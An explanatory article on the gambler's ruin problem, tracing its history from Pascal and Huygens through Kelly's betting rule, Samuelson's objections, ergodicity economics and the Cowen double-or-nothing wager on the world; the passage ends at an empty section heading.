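# Gambler's ruin and the certainty of ruin under repeated risky bets

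## 1656 to 1909: the gambler's ruin problem and its solution

Gambler's ruin is a group of results in probability theory about a player who has a limited amount of money and keeps betting. In the best-known result, a player who never stops playing a fair game, such as even-money bets on a fair coin, against an opponent with unlimited money will go broke with probability one. The mathematics began with a dice problem that Blaise Pascal posed to Pierre de Fermat in 1656. Investors use it to reason about how much to risk, and some writers on nuclear war and other catastrophes argue in the same way that a species that keeps running a small risk of extinction will eventually go extinct.

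Ruin here means reaching a state, such as having no money, from which play cannot continue. Probabilists call a state absorbing if a process can enter it but never leave; ruin and extinction are examples. An event has probability one when the chance of it not happening is zero, even if it is logically possible for it not to happen. For example, a fair coin could logically land heads for ever, but the chance of n heads in a row is 1/2^n, which falls below any positive number as n grows, so the chance of an endless run is zero. The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A game is fair, favourable or unfavourable to a player according to whether the expected gain per bet is zero, positive or negative.

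### Pascal's problem

The problem survives in a letter of 28 September 1656 from Pierre de Carcavi, an old friend of Fermat's, to the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens, which Richard Pulskamp translated in *Correspondence of Huygens Regarding Games of Chance* (2009). Someone throws three dice for two players. A total of 11 earns the first player a point and a total of 14 earns the second player one, but if the opponent has any points, the opponent loses one instead. The first to reach twelve points wins. In Carcavi's example, six 11s put the first player on six points, three 14s bring him back to three, and six more 14s leave him with nothing and his opponent with three. Pascal thought the question far harder than the others he had been working on and doubted that Fermat would solve it. Fermat replied at once that the player with 11 could bet 1,156 to 1 on himself, but not 1,157 to 1.

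Huygens answered two weeks later with a general rule. He had noticed that the cancelling of points can be ignored, because the winner is whoever first gets twelve points ahead. Three dice can fall in 216 ways, of which 27 make 11 and 15 make 14, so the odds on a single point are 9 to 5. To get the odds on the match, he raised each of these numbers to the power of the number of points needed to win. This gives 9^12 to 5^12, or 282,429,536,481 to 244,140,625, which is about 1,156.8 to 1 and lies between Fermat's two figures. A player with a 9 to 5 advantage on each point therefore loses only about one match in 1,158. Huygens tried other totals too. If the players wait for 13 and 17, the odds are 7 to 1 on a single point and 13,841,287,201 to 1 on the match, a result which he granted "will seem first rather strange".

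Huygens published the problem in 1657 as the last of the five exercises in *De Ratiociniis in Ludo Aleae*, his short treatise on games of chance, but restated it using tokens. Each player starts with 12. On a throw of 11, player A gives one to B, and on a 14, B gives one to A. Whoever gets all the tokens wins. The odds are the same as in the earlier version, but the loser now ends with nothing, and later mathematicians knew the problem in this form. Huygens gave the answer without a proof.

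Huygens's treatise contained the tool needed to solve the problem. He defined the value of a chance as the price at which a player could buy the same chance in an equitable game. If p equally likely cases yield a sum a and q cases yield b, the chance is worth (pa + qb)/(p + q). For example, three chances of winning 13 and two chances of winning 8 are worth 11. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Huygens, Christiaan* notes that his concept differs from the later concept of expected value, though the two give the same number in every case he treated, and that he did not use the word "probability" in his solutions.

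### The general solution

Suppose that a player holds i units, that the two players hold N units between them, and that in each round the player wins one unit with probability p and loses one with probability q = 1 − p. Write h(i) for the chance that the player ends with all N. After one round the player holds either i + 1 or i − 1 units, and the game goes on from there as if it had just begun. So

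h(i) = p·h(i+1) + q·h(i−1), with h(0) = 0 and h(N) = 1.

Because p + q = 1, the left side equals p·h(i) + q·h(i), and rearranging gives

h(i+1) − h(i) = (q/p)·[h(i) − h(i−1)].

Each further unit in hand thus improves the player's chances by q/p times as much as the unit before it did. The improvements form a geometric series, they must add up to 1 over the whole range from 0 to N, and summing the first i of them gives

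h(i) = [1 − (q/p)^i] / [1 − (q/p)^N] when p and q differ,

h(i) = i/N when p = q = 1/2.

The probability of ruin is 1 − h(i). One side eventually goes broke with probability one, because a run of N straight losses would end the game, and such a run occurs with probability one in an endless series of rounds.

For Pascal's weaker player, p is 5/14, q is 9/14, i is 12 and N is 24. The formula reduces to 1/[1 + (9/5)^12], or one in 1,158. *Solution to Huygen's Fifth Exercise* (Pulskamp, 2009) reaches the same result by a slightly different method, using the roots 1 and 9/5 of the quadratic equation 5r² − 14r + 9 = 0.

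In a fair game, two players with equal fortunes each have an even chance of ruin. But a player with 10 units who faces an opponent with 990 goes broke 99 times in 100, even though neither has an advantage on any single bet. This is because the opponent can survive a much longer losing streak.

Jakob Bernoulli and Abraham De Moivre both have a claim to the general solution. De Moivre published it first, giving the formula with a proof as Problem IX of *De Mensura Sortis*, a paper of 1711. Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* came out in 1713, eight years after his death. In it he solved Huygens's exercise and added the result for unequal fortunes and unequal chances, but Todhunter points out in *A History of the Mathematical Theory of Probability* (1865) that he gave no proof. Bernoulli may still have found the result first, because he wrote his commentary on Huygens before 1700, according to *The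 Division of Stakes or The Problem of Points*, an online history of a related problem.

### An opponent who cannot go broke

Now let the opponent's fortune grow without limit while the player's stays at i. Winning everything is no longer possible, and only one absorbing state is left, the one at zero. What happens to the formula depends on p. If p is 1/2 or less, h(i) shrinks to nothing as N grows, and ruin has probability one. If p is above 1/2, then (q/p)^N shrinks to nothing instead, h(i) settles at 1 − (q/p)^i, and the chance of ruin is

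(q/p)^i.

If the player wins each toss with probability 51%, q/p is 49/51. He goes broke about 67% of the time if he starts with 10 units, but only about 1.8% of the time if he starts with 100. He can make ruin as unlikely as he likes by starting with more money or betting in smaller units. As p falls to 1/2, (q/p)^i rises smoothly to 1, so a poor player with a very small advantage is almost as likely to go broke as one with no advantage.

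André-Marie Ampère, better known for his later work on electricity, treated this result fully in 1802. In *Considerations sur la Théorie Mathématique du Jeu* he set out to prove to gamblers that their ruin was a matter of calculation, not bad luck. He found the exact chance that the player goes broke at each game, then added up the chances. For a player with a single unit and a fair coin, ruin comes at the first flip with probability 1/2, at the third with probability 1/8, at the fifth with 1/16 and at the seventh with 5/128, which add up to about 73%. Ampère showed that the full series adds up to 1 in any fair or unfavourable game, and to the limit given by the formula above in a favourable one. He concluded that a player with a known edge can keep the risk of ruin below any chosen level by staking a small enough fraction of the original fortune. With the 51% coin, 173 units are enough to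 keep the risk under one in a thousand.

He called ruin a moral certainty, by which he meant that its probability is below 1 after any finite number of games but approaches 1 as the number of games grows. This is very nearly the modern idea of probability one.

Ampère justified the assumption of an infinitely rich opponent by arguing that someone who plays against all comers is in effect playing against a single opponent, society, whose wealth is practically unlimited. This reasoning doesn't apply to two friends of equal means who play only each other, or to two players of unequal means who agree to play too few games for either to lose everything. In both cases, neither player is at a disadvantage if the game is fair. The richer player gains an advantage when the number of games is unlimited.

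### How long ruin takes

Norton (2022), in *The Gambler's Ruin*, poses the problem as two questions, how probable ruin is and how long the play will last. The second has an answer as neat as the first. Let D(i) be the expected number of flips in a fair game before one side goes broke. One flip always happens, and it leads with equal chances to i + 1 or i − 1, so

D(i) = 1 + ½·D(i+1) + ½·D(i−1), with D(0) = D(N) = 0,

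and the solution is D(i) = i(N − i). Two players with 10 units each can expect 100 flips. A player with 10 units against an opponent with 990 can expect 9,900, which is surprisingly long for someone who is 99% sure to lose. As N goes to infinity so does i(N − i), and against an unlimited bank the expected time to ruin is infinite.

Ruin can be certain even though the expected wait for it is infinite. Half of the players who start with 10 units go broke within about 220 flips, but some of the others build up large holdings and take so long to lose them that the average wait has no finite value. About 8% of players who start with 10 units are still solvent after 10,000 flips, and about 0.8% after a million, so playing a hundred times as long reduces the proportion of survivors only by a factor of ten. Ampère conceded that with small enough stakes ruin might take more games than a person could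 play in a lifetime, and he exempted such players from his warning.

Vrbik (2012), in *Gambler's Ruin and First Passage Time*, considers repeated one-unit roulette bets on black, which wins on 18 of 37 numbers, against a casino with practically unlimited money. Each bet loses 1/37 of a unit on average, so 10 units last an average of 370 spins, or an evening or two. Ruin is also certain in a fair game against such a casino, but the expected time to ruin is infinite.

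### Average wealth and certain ruin

In a fair game, no single flip changes a player's average wealth, and neither does staying at zero after going broke. The average wealth of all players who start with 10 units is therefore exactly 10 after any finite number of flips, even though each player eventually goes broke with probability one.

The survivors' winnings keep the average at 10 units. After 10,000 flips some 92% of players have nothing, and the remaining 8% hold about 125 units each on average. After a million flips fewer than one player in a hundred is left, with about 1,250 units. The average also stays at 10 when the bank is finite. If the total in play is 1,000 units, one player in a hundred ends with all of it and the others end with nothing. If the total is a million, one player in 100,000 ends with all of it. The prize grows in proportion as the chance of winning it shrinks.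 When the bank is infinite, nobody ever collects, and the final average is zero instead of 10.

This result is consistent with the optional stopping theorem, which guarantees that, under certain conditions, no rule for when to quit can change a player's average wealth in a fair game. Quitting only when broke takes the average from 10 to 0, but the theorem requires at least one of three conditions: a fixed limit on the number of bets, a finite expected duration with bounded stakes, or a ceiling on the player's wealth while play lasts. A fair game against an unlimited bank meets none of them. Against a finite bank, the player's wealth cannot exceed N, so the theorem applies and gives the fair-game formula. The average final wealth, N·h(i), must equal the starting wealth i, so h(i) = i/N.

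In a fair game, a player with the bank's unlimited credit who follows the rule "play until 10 units ahead" is certain to win 10 units (with probability one). The rule requires that unlimited credit, and the average time it takes is infinite, which is why betting systems that are sure to win on paper do not make anyone rich.

It also follows that a bet need not be a bad one just because repeating it forever makes ruin certain. A gambler who plans to stop after 10,000 flips has a 92% chance of going broke, but his expected loss is zero. Whether he should mind depends on what money is worth to him, and Ampère disagreed with the naturalist Buffon about how to measure that. Buffon had argued that when two equally rich players stake half their fortunes against each other, both lose by it. The loser gives up half of what he had, while the winner gains only a third of what he then has, so the average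 is a loss of one twelfth. Ampère agreed that losing a sum usually hurts more than winning it pleases. But he thought any exact figure was arbitrary, because it must vary with a person's needs and rank. He also saw that it could not explain why long play ends in ruin, which follows from the sums of money alone.

### Ruin in a favourable game

In a fair or unfavourable game, a player who keeps staking one unit against an unlimited bank is certain to go broke. People sometimes wrongly extend this result to all gambling. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that "every gambler, if he continues long enough, must ultimately be ruined", and he applied the claim to insurance companies too, however careful their directors. Ullian (1962) showed that, on its most plausible reading, the passage commits Peirce to a false mathematical claim. The formula (q/p)^i shows how such a claim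 can fail. An insurer that charges more than its average losses is playing a favourable game, and with decent reserves it may well never go broke. A losing run long enough to exhaust its initial reserves will certainly come, but by then the company may have grown rich enough to survive it.

That escape depends on the stakes staying fixed as the fortune grows. Ampère noticed that a player who bets everything on each game is ruined by a single loss, which is certain to come eventually unless he cannot lose. Ruin is also certain under a less reckless habit, common among real gamblers, of raising the stake after a win and not lowering it after a loss. Suppose that after each win the player brings the stake up to at least one Nth of his current money, and never lowers it. Then N losses in a row are always enough to ruin him. If he can lose a bet at all, such a run will occur with probability one,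 however large N is.

The gambler eventually goes broke even when the odds favor him. Suppose he wins 60% of even-money bets, for an average gain of a fifth of each stake. After each win he raises his stake to a tenth of his money, and he does not lower it after a loss, so ten losses in a row will ruin him. The chance that any given ten bets all lose is about one in 9,500, and the average wait for such a run is about 15,900 bets. On average he will last no longer than that, and he may well go broke sooner. With a stake fixed at a tenth of his original fortune, he would have had a better than 98% chance of never going broke.

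This third claim is often cited to a 1909 paper by the American mathematician Julian Coolidge, *The Gambler's Ruin*, though the run of N losses is enough to prove it. It is also the claim most often confused with the other two, because all three end in the words "certain ruin". In the fair and unfavourable games, the odds cause the ruin, and varying the stakes cannot make them favourable. Here the odds are good and the staking rule causes the ruin, so a different rule can prevent it, such as staking a fraction of current wealth so that the amount staked falls after every loss.

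## 1956 to 1979: how much to stake when the odds are good

Suppose again that a player wins 60% of his even-money bets against an unlimited bank, this time by betting on heads with a biased coin. He maximizes his expected wealth by staking everything on every flip. His expected wealth then grows by a factor of 1.2 per round, reaching about 6.2 times his starting money after ten rounds. But he has money left only if all ten flips land heads, which has a probability of 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. He then holds 1,024 times his starting money. If he keeps betting this way indefinitely, he is certain to go broke, as Ampère had noticed.

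He could instead stake the smallest sum the bank accepts. This minimizes the chance of ruin, but it also minimizes the average gain, as Thorp (2006) points out in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*. Edward Thorp, the mathematician who worked out how to beat casinos at blackjack by counting cards, wanted a stake in between and found it in a paper on telephone engineering.

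### Kelly's rule

John Kelly worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who hears baseball results over a private wire while he can still bet on the games. The wire is noisy, so some reports are wrong. If 60% are right and the bets pay even money, the gambler is in the same position as the player with the coin.

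Let him stake the same fraction f of his current money every time. A win multiplies his money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so after W wins and L losses a starting sum V₀ has become

V = V₀·(1 + f)^W·(1 − f)^L.

The order of the wins and losses makes no difference. In a long run of bets the share of wins settles at p and the share of losses at q, by the law of large numbers. The growth rate, meaning the average change per bet in the logarithm of wealth, therefore settles with probability one at

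g(f) = p·log(1 + f) + q·log(1 − f).

To find the best fraction, set the derivative to zero:

p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f) = 0, which gives f = p − q.

For the 60% coin, the best stake is 20% of the player's money. A player with $25 bets $5, then $6 if he won or $4 if he lost. With natural logarithms, his growth rate is 0.0201, or about 2% per bet, so his money doubles about every 34 bets. If a winning bet pays b times the stake, the best fraction is (bp − q)/b, which is the average gain per dollar staked divided by the odds. When the average gain is 20% of the stake, the best stake is a fifth of the player's money at even odds, but only a twenty-fifth at 5 to 1, where he loses much more often.

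The table shows what different stakes on the 60% coin do to $100 over 300 bets.

| Stake | Growth rate per bet | Median result | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $9,100 | $38,000 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $42,000 | $12.9 million |
| 40% | −0.2% | $48 | $1.1 trillion |
| 100% | minus infinity | $0 | about $6 × 10^25 |

The average keeps rising with the stake, but the median (the result that half of the players beat) peaks near Kelly's 20% and then falls sharply. A few enormous fortunes pull the average above the median. Even at the 20% stake, fewer than one player in twenty does better than the average.

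Growth falls to zero at a stake of about 39%. Below that critical fraction, a player's wealth grows without limit with probability one. Above it, his wealth shrinks towards zero with probability one, even though every bet is in his favour. At exactly the critical fraction, his wealth swings for ever between very large and very small sums.

If money is infinitely divisible, a player who always keeps back part of it cannot reach zero, so even the player who stakes 40% is never strictly ruined. Thorp therefore extends "ruin" to include wealth that falls below any given level and stays there. With real money there is a smallest permitted bet, and a player who can no longer afford it is ruined in the ordinary sense. Thorp notes that this risk is negligible for a player within Kelly's limit if the smallest bet is tiny compared with his starting money.

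### How far a Kelly bettor can fall

A Kelly bettor can still lose most of what he has. The chance that his money ever falls to a fraction x of the starting sum is about x, so he has roughly a one-in-two chance of falling to half at some point and a one-in-ten chance of falling to a tenth.

The optional stopping theorem gives a short proof. Suppose a player starts with one unit, bets Kelly's stake on the 60% coin, and quits if his money, V, ever falls to x or below. Each bet multiplies 1/V by 1/1.2 with probability 0.6 or by 1/0.8 with probability 0.4. The average of these factors is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so 1/V behaves like a player's wealth in a fair game. The theorem applies because 1/V cannot go far above 1/x before he quits, so the final average of 1/V must still be 1. If he never falls to x, his money grows without limit and 1/V goes to zero. If he does, 1/V ends at about 1/x. The chance of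 falling to x, multiplied by 1/x, must therefore be about 1, so the chance is about x. Because the last loss can carry him a little below x, the exact chance for this coin lies between 0.8x and x.

Many gamblers find such falls hard to bear and stake less, a practice known as fractional Kelly. In Thorp's continuous approximation, which treats the bets as very small and very frequent, a player who stakes c times the Kelly fraction has a chance of x^(2/c − 1) of ever falling to a fraction x of the starting bankroll. At half the Kelly stake the exponent is 3, so the chance of ever falling to half is one in eight, and to a tenth, one in a thousand. The growth rate is a quarter lower than at the full Kelly stake. At twice the Kelly stake the exponent is zero, so a fall to any level above zero is certain.

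Thorp was also cautious because real gamblers and investors have to estimate their advantage and usually estimate it too high. They then stake too much, which can lose them everything, whereas staking too little would only reduce their growth. Someone who takes a 55% coin for a 60% one will stake 20% of his money when he should stake 10%, and his growth rate will be almost exactly zero.

### What Breiman proved

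Kelly had compared his gambler only with others who stake a fixed fraction, and he left open whether a strategy that varies the stakes with past results might do better. In 1961 the statistician Leo Breiman showed in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* that no such strategy does better in the long run.

One of his theorems compares a Kelly bettor with a player using any other strategy in the same game. With probability one, the ratio of the other player's wealth to the Kelly bettor's converges to a finite limit, and the expected value of that limit is at most 1. If the other player's stakes do not approach Kelly's as play goes on, the ratio goes to zero, which means the Kelly bettor's wealth grows without bound relative to the other player's. This happens when the other player always bets a fixed fraction different from Kelly's.

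The other theorem concerns the time it takes to reach a goal, such as a million dollars. As the goal rises, the Kelly bettor's average time to reach it becomes at least as short as under any other strategy. Another strategy may reach a modest goal sooner, but only by a limited number of bets, and that limit is the same for all goals and strategies. Breiman could not find the quickest strategy for a given finite goal. He conjectured that the player should follow Kelly until he is within a certain distance of the goal, and then stake just enough to reach it with one win. Fifty years later, Hayes (2011) disproved this with a computer-assisted counterexample.

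These results hold in the long run, which can be very long. Thorp compares two players who bet on the same flips of a 51% coin, one staking Kelly's 2% and the other 1%. The Kelly bettor has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of the other after 10,000 flips, and it takes 160,000 flips to raise this to 98%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, a paper in *Management Science*, reaches a similar conclusion for business ventures and speculative shares, though the Kelly strategy can pull ahead in a moderate number of plays when the risk is low.

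### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson raised a different objection, which holds however many bets are made. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, first published in 1971, Samuelson (2011) accepted that a Kelly bettor is almost sure to be richer than a rival after enough bets, but denied that this makes Kelly's rule the best one for the rival. He argued that a person choosing between gambles should maximise expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Expected utility depends on how much richer or poorer each outcome would leave the person, as well as on how likely it is. Kelly's rule maximises it only if utility is the logarithm of wealth.

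Suppose a player's utility is the square root of his wealth, so that four times the money is twice as good. On the 60% coin, he maximizes his expected utility by staking 5/13 of his money, or about 38%, on each flip. After 300 flips, a Kelly bettor will be ahead of him about 96% of the time. Yet the player's expected utility is about four times what Kelly's stake would give him, because he is so much richer in the remaining cases. Another 300 flips multiply this advantage by four again, while his chance of being ahead shrinks towards zero. The objection applies to cautious people too. For someone whose utility is −1/W, where W is wealth, the best stake is about 10%, and Kelly's 20% is too much however long the game lasts.

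Samuelson had attacked a related mistake in 1963, in *Risk and Uncertainty*. He had offered a colleague a bet on a coin toss, to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets, which together had less than one chance in 2,000 of losing him money. Samuelson replied that if the colleague would turn down the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way, he would turn down the hundredth bet, and therefore the ninety-ninth, and so on back to the first. Someone who maximises expected utility cannot refuse the single bet at all those levels of wealth and still accept the hundred.

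In 1979 Paul Samuelson restated his case against Kelly in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, written almost entirely in words of one syllable. He opens by granting that the Kelly bettor will almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

Kelly had already conceded much of this. If the game stops after a set number of bets, he wrote, whether to stake everything depends on how the gambler values being broke and being rich. He used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, not because he thought it measured what money is worth. His argument also assumes that the gambler can reinvest his winnings. His counterexample was a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return, since a loss this week takes nothing from next week's stake.

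William Ziemba, a finance professor who used Kelly's rule and taught it to fund managers, replied to Samuelson after Samuelson's death. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) accepts that the objections are correct in theory and supports them with a simulation that he and Donald Hausch published in 1986. A bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an average gain of 14%. In 1,000 runs at the full Kelly stake, the median result was $17,269, and 166 runs ended with more than a hundred times the starting money. But the bettor failed to come out ahead in 130 runs, and the worst run ended with $18. At half the stake, the median was $8,043, the bettor failed to come out ahead in only 46 runs, and the worst run ended with $145.

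Ziemba defends the rule by arguing that nobody needed to claim more for it than it delivers. He cites Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, who argued that a portfolio certain to overtake another eventually and stay ahead for ever can fairly be said to do better in the long run. Markowitz added that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay need not choose it for that reason.

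The mathematics is now mostly settled. Samuelson was right that the near certainty of ending up richer does not determine how much to stake, and anyone who recommended Kelly's rule to all investors on that ground was mistaken. Kelly's rule does, as its defenders said, give the fastest growth and close to the best median, which is what many investors want. Samuelson's objection also gives little support to staking everything. Over a long game, that is the best policy only for someone who values each extra dollar as much as the last, even at sums larger than all the money in existence.

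Such a player makes no mistake by his own standards if the number of bets is fixed. But he has no reason to fix it, since one more bet always raises his expected wealth. If he never stops betting, he goes broke with probability one.

### An experiment with a 60% coin

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested how people bet when they know the odds favour them. They gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin, long enough for about 300 flips. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players could stake any part of their balance on either side and kept what they had at the end, up to a limit of $250, which they learned only when a bet could take them to it. Most of the players were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms.

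In the experimenters' simulations, a player who staked a constant 10% to 20% of his balance had a 95% chance of reaching the limit. Only 21% of the participants reached it, even counting everyone who finished with at least $200, and 28% went bust, defined as finishing with less than $2. The average payout was $91. Eighteen people staked their entire balance on a single flip. The average bet was a sensible 15% of the player's balance, but many players swung between stakes that were much too small and much too large. Some raised their bets after losing. Only five had heard of the Kelly criterion, but two of them still did poorly.

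Kelly's rule falls slightly short of the best strategy for this game, because gains beyond the limit are worthless and the number of flips is finite. *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game*, an online analysis, worked backwards from the last flip to find the strategy with the highest expected payout. That strategy earns $246.61 on average, compared with about $240 for the constant stakes that Haghani and Dewey recommend. A player with $25 and no more than three flips left should stake all of it, since he has little time to use anything he holds back. With 150 flips left, he should stake only $3 or $4, less than Kelly's $5.

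Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, defends some of the bold players. For someone with savings outside the game, $25 is a small part of total wealth, and staking the full $25 can be rational even with logarithmic utility. This argument is good when few flips remain or winnings have no limit, but it is weaker for this game, which limited the payout to $250. A player who stakes everything on the first flip has a 40% chance of ending with nothing, so his expected payout cannot exceed $150. Outside savings also cannot explain the bets on tails, which lose money on average. Two thirds of the players bet on tails at least once, and nearly half did so more than five times.

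## 1983 to 2026: double or nothing with the world, and which average counts

Hardly anyone values a second billion dollars as much as the first, so it is easy to justify not staking everything on the 60% coin. Refusing such a bet is harder to justify when the stakes are lives. Many utilitarians think that a happy life is worth the same however many other happy people there are, so two Earths are exactly twice as good as one. Someone who holds this view is risk-neutral about lives, meaning that they judge a gamble only by the expected number of happy lives. They therefore have to accept a double-or-nothing bet on the whole world at any odds better than even.

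### The wager

The bet is named after the philosopher Thomas Hurka. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, argued that extra people add more value when the population is low than when it is high, so that doubling a large population less than doubles its value. *The train to crazy town*, an essay about how far utilitarians must follow their own arguments, quotes the now familiar version of the wager from the blogger Sam Atis. Pressing a button has a 51% chance of creating a new world and doubling all the utility in existence, and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Anyone who wants the highest expected total utility should press it, and if the world survives, they get the same offer again.

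| Plays | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 6 in 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 7.2 |
| Without end | 0 | none | 0 |

The expected value rises by 2% with each play. But the world lasts only about two plays on average.

The economist Tyler Cowen put this wager to Sam Bankman-Fried in January 2022, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed ten months later, and planned to give away most of his fortune. He had just agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest total happiness, and that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare. He said he would play if the two Earths were in universes that could not interact. Otherwise,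 the first might have colonised the second anyway, so a duplicate would not double the value. Cowen told him to hold all that constant and asked how likely it was that anything would be left after he kept playing. Bankman-Fried replied that the game might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

That is true of any fixed number of plays, since even after a hundred there is a tiny chance of 10^30 Earths, but not of a player who never stops, because he loses everything with probability one.

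### Peters's coin

The physicist Ole Peters thinks the trouble with such bets lies in the expected value itself. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he argues that many puzzles in economics disappear once economists ask whether a quantity is ergodic. A quantity is ergodic if its average over many players at one moment (the ensemble average) equals its average over one player's long run of bets (the time average), which is often not true of wealth.

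In his best-known example, a fair coin raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a single player who keeps going gets about as many tails as heads, and each pair of one head and one tail multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. If many players start with $100 and play 100 rounds, they end with about $13,000 on average, but the median player has 52 cents and only 14% are ahead.

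A player who stakes a quarter of his wealth gains 12.5% on heads and loses 10% on tails. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies his wealth by 1.0125, so it grows by about 0.6% a round. Kelly's rule gives this same stake for this coin.

Peters and his collaborators call their approach ergodicity economics. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) propose that people should, and largely do, maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time. They describe a gamble in which expected utility rises by 5% a round while any individual gambler's utility falls by about 5% a round in the long run. They would refuse it because the chance that a gambler's utility falls at that rate approaches one as he keeps playing. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), an early paper in the same line of work, objects that using an ensemble average assumes an infinite number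 of parallel universes.

Cowen's wager looks like an extreme case of Peters's coin. The ensemble average grows by 2% a play, but any one world soon ends, and people have only one. Some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their resources, hoped this difference would let them refuse the wager while still holding that only consequences matter.

The growth rate is too crude a measure for that purpose. It is minus infinity whenever a bet carries any chance of total loss, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Suppose that a bet destroys the world with a probability of one in a trillion and otherwise makes it a thousand times better. This bet is exactly as bad as Cowen's by growth rate. The usual remedy of staking only a fraction is also unavailable, since nobody can stake a quarter of the world on the button. A single press also has no long run over which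 to take a time average. *Menger 1934 revisited* itself accepts that time averages matter in practice only if the system has enough time to go through its possible outcomes.

### The economists' reply

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, reply that expected utility never needed ergodicity or parallel universes. A person can maximise it in a choice he faces only once, and nobody has to receive the average. He has to imagine outcomes that will never happen, as does anyone who makes a decision under uncertainty.

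They also give a case in which maximizing the growth rate leads to a bad choice. Someone with $10,000 chooses between two processes that each run for three rounds. In the first, every round divides his wealth by 1,000, which leaves him with a thousandth of a cent. In the second, every round multiplies his wealth by 10 with a probability of 99.99%, and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000. The first has the higher average growth rate because the second's rare disaster is so extreme. Yet more than 99.9% of the time the second leaves him with $10 million, and practically everyone would choose it. A defender of Peters could answer that three rounds are too few for growth rates to matter, and that over millions of rounds the disaster would come. But then the growth rate is not a general rule for choosing well, and the defender needs another rule for short games.

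The two approaches give the same advice on Peters's coin if utility is the logarithm of wealth. Expected utility can also handle any fixed number of rounds by treating them as one larger bet. Two rounds of the coin, for example, are a single bet with a 25% chance of gaining 125%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of losing 64%.

Expected utility can also justify refusing Cowen's wager, without any theory of time averages. If the value of the world rises with the square root of the number of Earths, one press is worth 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, against 1 for leaving the button alone. Anyone with this utility function should refuse even the first press.

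Ergodicity economics, however, gives a risk-neutral person no reason to change his mind, as Samuelson could have pointed out. He already knows that a hundred plays will almost certainly destroy the world, but he accepts them because he gives full weight to the tiny chance of ending up with 10^30 Earths.

### The Copenhagen experiment

Ergodicity economics also predicts that people will be more cautious when each bet multiplies their wealth than when each bet adds or subtracts a fixed sum. With fixed sums, wealth grows fastest for a player who maximises the expected gain in money, but when bets multiply wealth, it grows fastest for one who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. A person with one fixed utility function for wealth would apply the same function in both settings.

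David Meder and colleagues tested this in Copenhagen, in an experiment published in 2021. Doctor and colleagues, who examined the working paper in 2020, describe its design. In one setting, gambles added sums to a participant's running total or subtracted them, and in the other, they multiplied the total by a factor. Each participant took part in both settings, starting each with about $150 and then making 312 choices between two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. At the end, the experimenters drew ten rounds at random and paid out the result, within limits of zero and about $560. Participants avoided risk more when outcomes multiplied their total, and the utility functions that best fitted their choices differed between the two settings, as Peters had predicted.

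Doctor and colleagues doubt that growth rates explain the difference. The experimenters had analysed each choice as if the participant would be paid for it at once, but he received only the final sum. Multiplied outcomes are also harder to calculate than added ones, and people are known to be warier of odds they can't judge. A clear failure of expected utility would not surprise economists, who have known since Maurice Allais's work in the 1950s that people often violate it. The difference in caution fits Peters's theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people find multiplication confusing. In any case, evidence about how people bet with $150 can't show that a risk-neutral person is wrong to gamble with the world.

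### Why there is no best plan

The risk-neutral player has a problem by his own standard. If he plans to play n times and then stop, the expected value is 1.02^n Earths, so planning one more play is always 2% better. But if he never stops, he ends with nothing, which is worse than every finite plan, including not playing at all. *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion* (Cowen, 2001) makes the general point that an unlimited list of ever better options has no best member, just as there is no largest number.

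Leaving the stopping point to chance makes the difficulty worse. If he draws one of 100 tickets before each play and must stop if he draws a particular one, the world survives with a probability of about 2%, which is far better than after a hundred plays. The expected value is infinite. It is the sum of the contributions from stopping before the first play, after one play, after two and so on. Each contribution is 0.99 × 1.02, or 1.0098, times the one before, so the sum grows without limit. The expected value is also infinite for any other chance of stopping below about 1.96% per play, so it cannot be used to rank these plans against one another.

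This is a version of the St Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle in which a prize doubles each time a coin lands heads, until the first tails ends the game. The expected payout is infinite, but nobody would pay much to play. In the same conversation, Bankman-Fried told Cowen that expected-value calculations work well only while the numbers are finite, and that he knew of no one who had thought about infinite value and was happy with where it led.

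### Stopping, accepting or setting a ceiling

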